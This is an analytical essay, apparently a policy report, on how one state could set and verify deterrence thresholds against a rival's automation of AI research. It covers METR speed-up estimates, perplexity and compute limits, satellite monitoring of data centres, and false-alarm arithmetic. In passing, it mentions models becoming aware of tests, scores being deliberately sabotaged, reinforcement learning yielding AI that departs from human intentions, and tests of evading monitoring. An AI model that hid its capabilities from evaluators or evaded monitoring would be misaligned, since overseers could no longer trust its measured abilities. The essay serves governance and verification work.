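A wants to deter full automation of AI research, and the published definitions differ most on this capability. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its High level where a model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Its Critical level is full automation, which OpenAI would recognise by either a superhuman research agent or a generation of model progress that takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to AI progress that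 accelerates substantially from historical rates.

The definitions in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) matter more for A and B, because the authors work at both Chinese and Western institutions and drew on a workshop of 20 experts from several countries. A laboratory crosses the paper's Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering. The test is whether giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the laboratory's engineers and researchers.

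That definition is more exact than it looks, and it converts into a speed. Let *s* be how many times as fast the laboratory works with AI as without it, and let *L* be the share of output that it would lose along with half its staff. Giving up AI would cost 1 − 1/*s* of output. The laboratory has therefore crossed the threshold when

1 − 1/*s* > *L*, which means *s* > 1/(1 − *L*).

If losing half the staff would halve output, the threshold is a speed of 2. If the laboratory has more people than its chips can keep busy, and would lose only 30 percent of its output, the threshold falls to about 1.4. The threshold for "most research and engineering" could therefore be above or below A's line at 1.5, depending on how much output the laboratory would lose in a hypothetical layoff.

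AI agents cross Threshold Two, which concerns danger, if they could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly (for example, within a year), with little computing power and little human help. Capabilities are "catastrophic" if they are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little" human help means a handful of people with generic technical skills, and "little" computing power means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, a generous limit. B would cross this threshold by owning such a system, even if B never let it improve that far.

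Clymer and colleagues call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They designed the thresholds to help researchers and officials agree on what to prepare, and they think most preparations take more than two years. A would be misusing the thresholds if it made them triggers for sabotage without revising them.

These definitions show that A's own lines are ambiguous, because "three times as fast" could describe the researchers' work or the research project as a whole. Suppose half of a project's time goes to human work and half to waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the human work four times as fast, the project takes 62.5 percent of its former time, so it is only 1.6 times as fast.

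Experts disagree widely about how much gains in staff productivity speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a gain of about 40 times, ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this. Its author guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough, and that a 40-fold gain would far more than double progress. If people this close to the subject can differ by a factor of eight, B's engineers could honestly believe that B was still below a line that A's analysts honestly believed it had crossed.

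METR, an independent evaluator, has made the most serious attempt to measure the speed-up. It spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, where it studied internal data and scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. According to a summary by Globaia, a science-communication group, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, mostly because AI was helping researchers rather than working alone.

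The low end of METR's range is below A's line 1, and the high end is on line 2. METR's baseline also differs from A's, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025. An invited evaluator with three months of access could not say with confidence which of A's first two lines the company had crossed, whereas A would have to judge B from another country.

Google DeepMind has given two accounts of how much AI speeds up its AI development, and they are hard to reconcile. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and an internal index of capability had risen steadily. The company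 credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

One of the statements may be wrong, or the two may reflect their settings. A developer faces consequences if its safety report says a threshold has been reached, while in an interview it has reason to sound ahead of its competitors. Both statements could also be true. Suppose that the easy discoveries are running out, so that researchers without AI would now advance at half their old pace. If AI makes them twice as fast, the index keeps rising at its usual rate, even though progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI.

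To draw a line based on how much AI speeds up research, A therefore has to specify a baseline. The two obvious choices are the historical pace of research and the pace B would manage without AI. The historical pace is on record, but B could automate almost all of its research and still stay under a limit based on it. The pace without AI is closer to what A cares about, but no one can observe it.

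Line 4 does not depend on speed. Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company wrote that it was "not there yet". In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a red line against AI improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but Clymer and colleagues note that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. Anthropic now publishes the share of its AI research that AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That share is useful to know, but measuring line 4 by it makes the line another matter of degree.

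### Time horizons

If what A wants to deter is continuous, A might do better to pick a good continuous measure and mark points on it. Ordinary tests are poor measures for this because models eventually get almost every question right. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so scores effectively top out near 93 percent.

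METR's time horizons have no such ceiling in principle. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. If a model completes almost all tasks that take a person five minutes, half of those that take two hours and almost none that take two days, its horizon is two hours. In March 2025 METR found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

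The trend has since steepened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40 percent acceleration in time horizons starting in October 2024, and a 90 percent acceleration in Epoch's index of many benchmarks starting in April 2024. AI systems would have reached lines scheduled from the older trend earlier than planned.

A could draw its lines at time horizons of a day, a week and a month. These are salient and easy to understand, but nothing in AI research changes when a model moves from six-day tasks to eight-day ones. Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because METR has to find people to do them and time their work. A model that fails half of its week-long tasks may be very useful to a laboratory that can easily check the results, but of little use to one that can't tell which half failed, so the same horizon could mean very different research speeds in A and B.

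### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on AI capability, with safeguards due before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The proposed yardstick came from their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that companies should track how well their models do this.

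Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by a text it has not seen. The model reads one token at a time (a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the actual tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* ).

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

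That happens to be close to where Pachocki expects trouble. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him predicting "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7 on OpenAI's scale. He adds that he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to commit to stopping at agreed limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

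Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but raised three objections to loss as a limit. The main one is that loss reflects only the first stage of training, called pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, and this can add a great deal of ability while the loss barely moves. Faisal reports the figures that Kaplan used, with ability scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

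| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes the same point with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which have similar losses although they are almost three years apart.

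Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily game the measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that changes to training could worsen the loss without weakening the model. Davidmanheim considers pretraining loss harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer who deliberately sabotages the score could do so easily. A rival state under threat of attack has strong reason to do this, even if companies that want the scheme to work might not.

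The third objection is that a cap would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between models because they divide text differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two equally good models have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, and one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. The second looks much nearer to a limit of 0.7. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is simple, and they are right about the arithmetic. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* multiplies the second model's loss per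 token by its own token count and divides by the first model's: 0.8 × 125 / 100 = 1.0. Agreeing on a test text is harder, because OpenAI used its own private code, which it is unlikely to share with a rival, and a model trained on the test text will score too well.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also shows mathematically that lower perplexity does not guarantee a more accurate model. A model that is usually right but very overconfident when it is wrong can have higher perplexity than one that makes more mistakes with less confidence.

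Still, evenly spaced lines can leave much less time for each response if progress speeds up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Crossing Pachocki's window from 0.7 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old rate but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. If A set lines that seem to leave almost a year for each response, B might reach the next line before A had finished discussing the last.

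Kaplan would keep loss as one of four measures. The others are a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the laboratories to check the numbers. Four measures are harder to game than one, but A and B would have to agree on what happens when only some exceed their limits.

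### Narrow lines and gains after training

Abecassis observed that AI capabilities advance together, which Pachocki's account of where ability comes from would explain. This is a problem for lines drawn at narrow capabilities, because B might cross A's line while pursuing something A doesn't object to, such as better medical research, and find out only when it tests the finished model. A's threat would do little to deter B from crossing a line it didn't know it was about to cross.

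Developers can limit some capabilities by leaving certain biology papers out of the training data or by training a model to refuse certain requests. These methods are much less practical for AI research, because it consists largely of programming, mathematics and running experiments, the same skills that customers pay for.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, where they tried to define the work that a limit on AI progress should cover. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy for a classification that tracks what really improves capabilities. They therefore err on the side of including harmless work, because a company under pressure will relabel whatever it can. The simplest definition they consider would count everything an AI company does. If A drew a similarly broad line, B would find it harder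 to evade but would see it as an attack on its whole technology industry.

A model's abilities can also improve after its developer has finished testing it. Further training can add abilities, as the step from GPT-4o to o3 shows, and better tools or more computing time per task can add more without any training. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on Anthropic's model of that name, warned that outside testers with limited access could miss dangerous abilities that users would later draw out with more time and better techniques. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, which is another reason to doubt a low score.

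A test result is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do. If B's model scores just under a limit in March, the same model with better software around it may be over the limit by June. The Chinese framework's yellow line makes sense for a developer, who can stop early and leave a margin. Between rivals the margin has a drawback, because A would have to threaten B over a model that no one can show is over the limit.

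### Scoring state A's four lines

The scores below are judgements about how the invented example does on six tests. Four of the tests come from the weaknesses that Altman and Miller identified, and the other two are stakes and timing. A line counts as complete if B can't reach fully automated research without crossing it.

| Test | Line 1: 1.5 times as fast | Line 2: 3 times | Line 3: 10 times | Line 4: no human directs |
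|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient | Weak | Weak | Fair | Strong |
| Precise | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Verifiable | Weak | Weak | Fair | Weak |
| Complete | Strong | Fair | Weak | Fair |
| Worth enforcing | Weak | Fair | Strong | Fair |
| Seen in time | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak |

Line 3 is slightly salient because 10 is a round number, and slightly verifiable because a tenfold speed-up would probably show in what B releases or deploys. It is incomplete because B could automate everything and stay under the line by working at only five times the unaided speed. Line 4 is the only one that marks a difference in kind, but B can satisfy it with a single official who approves whatever the machines propose.

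The timing scores assume that A notices at all. If A took about three months to notice, as long as METR spent inside Anthropic, B would in that time make four and a half months of progress at line 1, nine months at line 2 and two and a half years at line 3.

The weak precision scores are the easiest to improve. A could say whether it means the speed of researchers or the speed of research, and which baseline it is using. It could also replace line 4 with specific acts, such as starting a large training run that no named person has approved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule of this type, under which companies would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.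 Days are easy to count, but someone still has to observe when B's waiting period begins.

The first two lines are too close together, however carefully they are worded. They are a factor of 2 apart, while METR's plausible range, from 1.3 to 3, spans a factor of 2.3. A would often be unable to tell which of the two B had crossed, and so which promised response applied. Lines 2 and 3 are a factor of 3.3 apart, which leaves some room for error. A would probably do better to attach its first public response to line 2, and either drop line 1 or keep it as a private signal to look more closely.

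## Finding out whether a rival has crossed a line, and how soon

State A's most promising first line is line 2, where AI triples the speed of state B's research. A can't measure this speed from outside, so it has to rely on indicators.

| Indicator | What A can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Roughly how much computing power B could have | B may smuggle chips or use them for something else |
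| Data centres | Where the chips probably are | One site can serve many customers |
| Electricity use | Whether the chips are running | Inefficient chips use more power for the same work |
| Training compute (the calculations that go into a model) | How large a model B could build | Better methods need less of it |
| Staff movements | Which projects B considers important | Automated research needs fewer people |
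| Published results | What B's released models can do | B chooses what to publish |

### Two data centres seen from above

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power its chips can draw. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images of that equipment to estimate the size of data centres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, at 946 megawatts and the computing power of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

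Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips perform less computation per watt. If A judged Horinger by its power alone, it would overestimate the site's computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. In the other two, coloured "ghosts" around the fan blades in some images indicated that the fans were turning, and one image seemed to show water vapour above a tower. Epoch also noticed parked cars. To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale.

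This is impressive for an estimate made without entering the site, but its 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a nearly fourfold range. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, assumes that a laboratory has to quadruple its research computing to double its pace. On that assumption, this much uncertainty about B's chips would leave A unsure of B's research speed by a factor of about two, even if A knew everything else about B's laboratory.

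Colossus 2 was easier to estimate because its owner disclosed details about it. Epoch AI could check its images against the processor and megawatt figures in SpaceX's stock-market filing and against Elon Musk's public posts. A state that expects sabotage is unlikely to disclose as much. Even in the United States, where information is more open, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that only about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

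Estimates of national totals are less reliable. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, who sell their own estimate of China's data-centre capacity, report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as one of several layers of verification.

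Analysts also can't infer much from a data center's capacity about how it is used. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division, and satellite images can't show which of them is training a model and which is answering customers' questions.

### What stays inside the laboratory

A laboratory's most capable model is often unreleased. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic depended on access that a rival state would not get. The public's information about the research model behind OpenAI's September pause comes from OpenAI. Published results therefore show a state what its rival could do some time ago, and the rival controls how long the delay is.

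Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, described four obstacles to observing a rival in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

- Chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much.
- Progress may come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency has understood them.
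- Many laboratories, some with several sites, do the work, so there is a great deal to watch.
- Espionage can itself provoke a crisis, since the files that reveal how far a rival has got may also show the spy how to catch up.

Arnold uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, to show that chip counts are an unreliable guide to a rival's AI capabilities. The model cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and counting DeepSeek's chips would not have helped US officials anticipate it. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

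These obstacles can cause both false alarms and missed breakthroughs. In one of Arnold's cases, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it takes to be a bid for superintelligence, but China is only building a national cloud service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design until it is too late. A government that suspects a breakthrough has to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking without it. Its rival can foresee this and may decide to attack first.

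In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed a deterrence framework. MAIM's inspections and agreed escalation ladders are meant to make that situation less volatile. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground.

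Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right about where the danger comes from. But their reply defends MAIM as an improvement on an unstructured race, and a state can accept that and still be unable to tell whether its rival has crossed a particular line. They expect inspections to fill this gap over time, with threats of sabotage giving states a reason to accept them. Abecassis had already objected that this is circular, because A needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a working threat to obtain them. He thinks A could avoid this problem only by threatening things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, and that B would regard such a threat as blackmail.

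### Why inspection may cost too much

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a rival that wanted to prove its innocence might refuse inspectors. They draw on their comparison of the major weapon technologies of the last 150 years. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

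Warships look different from cargo ships, so a rival can count them from a distance. Uranium plants are harder to assess because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside. States have tolerated these inspections because nuclear technology is specialized, and an inspector who walks through a power station learns very little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

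The same AI model can plan deliveries or air strikes. To find out which it is used for, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. That would expose commercial secrets and weaknesses in every weapon system that relies on the model. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors cannot verify a limit without exposing more than a state will accept. They consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for this reason.

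A's problem with B is slightly different, because A wants to distinguish research that produces more capable AI from the routine use of existing AI. Both may be civilian and take place in the same building. The dead zone therefore includes A's lines, and the distinction A needs to make is, if anything, finer than the one Vaynman and Volpe had in mind.

The argument is strongest against inspecting capabilities. An inspector who only counts chips and measures their activity learns much less about a model's design than one who inspects its capabilities, so a limit on computing power might at least partly avoid the dead zone.

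### Limits on computing power

A compute limit caps the number of calculations used to train a model, which makes it more precise than a threshold such as "three times as fast". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Abecassis works, has proposed a treaty with limits of this kind. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares it with seven other proposals. MIRI's draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. It would require monitoring of training runs that use 10²² or more, and of clusters with more than 16 H100s.

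Two other proposals in the comparison set their bans at 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Nothing special happens to a model at either number, so a compute limit is as arbitrary as a speed limit of 50 km/h. The level chosen also determines whether anyone can enforce the limit. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed for typical training.

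| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | about 790 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Cooling resembles that of a hotel or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Satellites can usually identify it |
| 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 38 minutes | 26 days | Hard to miss |

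Satellites could help enforce a ban at 10²⁷, because any cluster that can break it within a few years is large. But a ban at MIRI's level covers clusters that B could hide in an ordinary commercial building. This is presumably why MIRI's draft starts monitoring at 16 chips. Monitoring at that level works only if inspectors know where nearly all the chips are.

The visibility column comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who looked for the size at which each detection method fails. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. In a test they cite, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of those below. The test was small, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But their figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide.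 They could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the builder actively concealed them.

Purchase records narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, although its catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the total. They expect investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave around a million chips with no known owner, more than twice as many as Colossus 2 contains.

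Algorithmic progress weakens a compute limit wherever the states set it. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁷ calculations today would then take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. If the states leave their limit where it is, B can legally train a more capable model every year. If they lower it to keep up, it eventually falls below the amount of computing that satellites can detect. New chips make detection harder still by fitting the same computing power into smaller buildings.

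A limit on training runs also doesn't cover much of the work that worries A. B could keep every run below 10²⁴ and still use thousands of AI researchers to plan small experiments. MIRI's draft therefore restricts some research as well as compute.

### What inspectors could check in 2026

Researchers have made more progress on checking chips at known locations than on finding hidden ones. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and one, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. They expect this to keep working if the compute limit falls, because inspectors would track individual chips rather than large clusters.

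Inspectors could later confirm that a chip had stayed in place by timing how long it takes to answer a trusted computer nearby, a check described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of that computer. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The paper classes this check as non-invasive, but describes audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies supply to each customer as relatively invasive.

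Such audits would not cover B's own data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares cloud companies to banks, through which regulators monitor financial transactions, but notes that a developer with its own chips doesn't need a cloud company.

Inspectors at a declared site also have to find out what the chips are doing, and neither state will trust a measuring device built by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going into and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to interpret the record, and the method does not address undeclared clusters.

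*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could enforce limits on research itself. It notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier, so an inspector can watch the large clusters and keep track of those experts. But the paper also expects AI to automate research, and the experts' movements would then reveal less. A would lose this indicator as B approached line 4, where no human directs the research.

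### False alarms and missed crossings

A therefore has to act on indicators that are sometimes wrong. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B has crossed line 2, and it watches for a sudden rise in power use at B's main research site. Suppose also that A would see such a rise in 80 percent of cases where B has crossed the line and in 20 percent of cases where it has not.

If B has crossed the line in 100 of 1,000 such situations, an indicator that is right 80 percent of the time raises an alarm in 80 of them. It also raises an alarm in 180 of the 900 situations where B has not crossed. Only 80 of the 260 alarms are real, so after one alarm the chance that B has crossed the line is about 31 percent, and A would probably be wrong to conclude that it has.

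A second, independent alarm with the same accuracy raises the chance that the rival has crossed the line from about 31 percent to 64 percent, because it goes off in 64 of the 80 real cases and 36 of the 180 false ones. Each alarm multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so they go from 1:9 to 4:9 and then to 16:9.

Independent alarms are hard to get. Suppose the second alarm tracks B's chip purchases, and both the purchases and the rise in power use come from one new data centre. If the second alarm always repeats the first, the chance stays at 31 percent. If half the time it repeats the first and otherwise it is independent, the chance rises only to 40 percent. Epoch's work on Horinger has a mild version of this problem. Its estimate of the site's computing power already uses Huawei's chip sales, so an analyst who treated the estimate and the sales as separate warnings would count the sales twice.

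B can also weaken an indicator deliberately. Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. If B hides enough of its power use that the alarm goes off in only 40 percent of real crossings, one alarm raises A's estimate of the probability that B has crossed the line to just 18 percent.

A could wait for two independent alarms before it responds, and it would then miss 36 percent of real crossings instead of 20 percent. But the effect on B's incentives is better than it looks:

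| A responds after | Chance of a response if B complies | Chance of a response if B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 20% | 80% |
| Two independent alarms | 4% | 64% |

Crossing the line raises B's chance of punishment by 60 percentage points under either rule. But a compliant B is one-fifth as likely to be punished under the two-alarm rule as under the other, so A's assurance is much more believable.

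Deterrence can work even if some crossings are missed. In Gan's example, a state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 1.0 if it cheats and the other side finds out in time. With a 32 percent chance of timely detection, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Gan assumes that every reported violation is real, but false alarms would make the bargain worse for both states.

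### Warning time and the speed of progress

A second alarm takes time to arrive, and B's research speeds up in the meantime. If the speed-up from AI doubles every *d* months, B goes from 3 times to 10 times the unaided speed in

*d* × log₂(10/3) ≈ 1.74 × *d* months.

If A needs three months to detect a crossing, one to decide on a response, and two more for the response to take effect, the full cycle lasts six months. The last column of the table shows how early A would have to draw its line for that cycle to finish before B reached 10 times the unaided speed.

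| Speed-up doubles every (assumed) | Time from 3 to 10 times | B's speed six months after reaching 3 times | Latest useful line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 21 months | 4.2 times | 7.1 times |
| 6 months | 10 months | 6 times | 5 times |
| 3 months | 5 months | 12 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 month | under 2 months | 192 times | None |

The figure of 192 is a calculation, not a forecast, because the need to run experiments and a shortage of chips would probably slow B down long before then. But the last column shows a serious constraint on graduated deterrence. If the speed-up doubles every six months, A can respond after B crosses line 2 and see the effect before B reaches line 3. If it doubles every three months, A's response to line 2 arrives just after B has passed line 3. If it doubles every month, no line is early enough for A to respond in time.

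Strategists disagree about which row is realistic. Abecassis notes that some people find it plausible that fully automated research would move too fast for a rival to detect and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja interpret this as a worry about days or weeks. They reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of such research and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. That would be enough for a state that could detect and respond within weeks, but the low end of that range is shorter than A's cycle.

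In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In a model Gan fitted to that scenario, the first half of the progress took about 15 months and the second half about three. If A did not notice until the halfway point, it would have about three months left, half the time it needs.

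*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that years of progress could take months or less. A laboratory can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better chips need factories that take years to build. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated an 18 percent chance that AI would soon make six years of progress in two, even if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Progress at that speed would cross A's line 2, so the forecasters mostly doubted that B would reach the line at all, although experts remain divided.

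### A measured trend in research skill

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, which is one ingredient of research speed. It gave the models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested proposed the experiments, and a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard. A model counted as twice as efficient as the expert if it needed 20 hours of computing to match a score that took the expert 40.

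The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then. If B's research speed followed this trend, B would go from line 2 to line 3 in about five months. Given the uncertainty in the trend, it could take between three and nine months, so A's six-month cycle might be too slow.

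Research speed probably rises more slowly than this. Better experiments don't shorten B's wait for new chips, and the test problems gave quick, easily checked results. The models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. But a run with Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as one with a human expert, so a laboratory could afford many more attempts.

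Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a calculation they call naive. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. A could run tests like these on any model B releases, but again it would learn nothing about the models B doesn't release.

### Warning time during a pause

Persuading B to stop might gain A less time than A hopes. Gan models a leading state and a follower six months behind it that both pause their research but keep installing chips. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it first complied for a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, because it would have more chips.

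An inspection system that uncovers cheating within ten months would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later, even though neither side's AI had improved. If the follower starts with as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months from the outset. These numbers depend on Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months. If chips accumulated more slowly, the window would still shrink, but more slowly.

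In Gan's main example, the states stop finding the agreement worthwhile after about 19 months, because a shorter window requires more monitoring than they are willing to pay for. If monitoring costs twice as much, they never agree at all. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the exposure of secrets that worries Vaynman and Volpe, which could easily be the larger drawback.

### The case for a shorter period of uncertainty

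Most of this suggests that slow progress is safer, since it gives A more time. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that a long approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities, is more dangerous because governments are unsure of their rivals' capabilities, intentions and limits while it lasts. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led to repeated nuclear crises. Faster development would shorten the uncertain period, and she thinks AGI could then help governments predict how a crisis might unfold.

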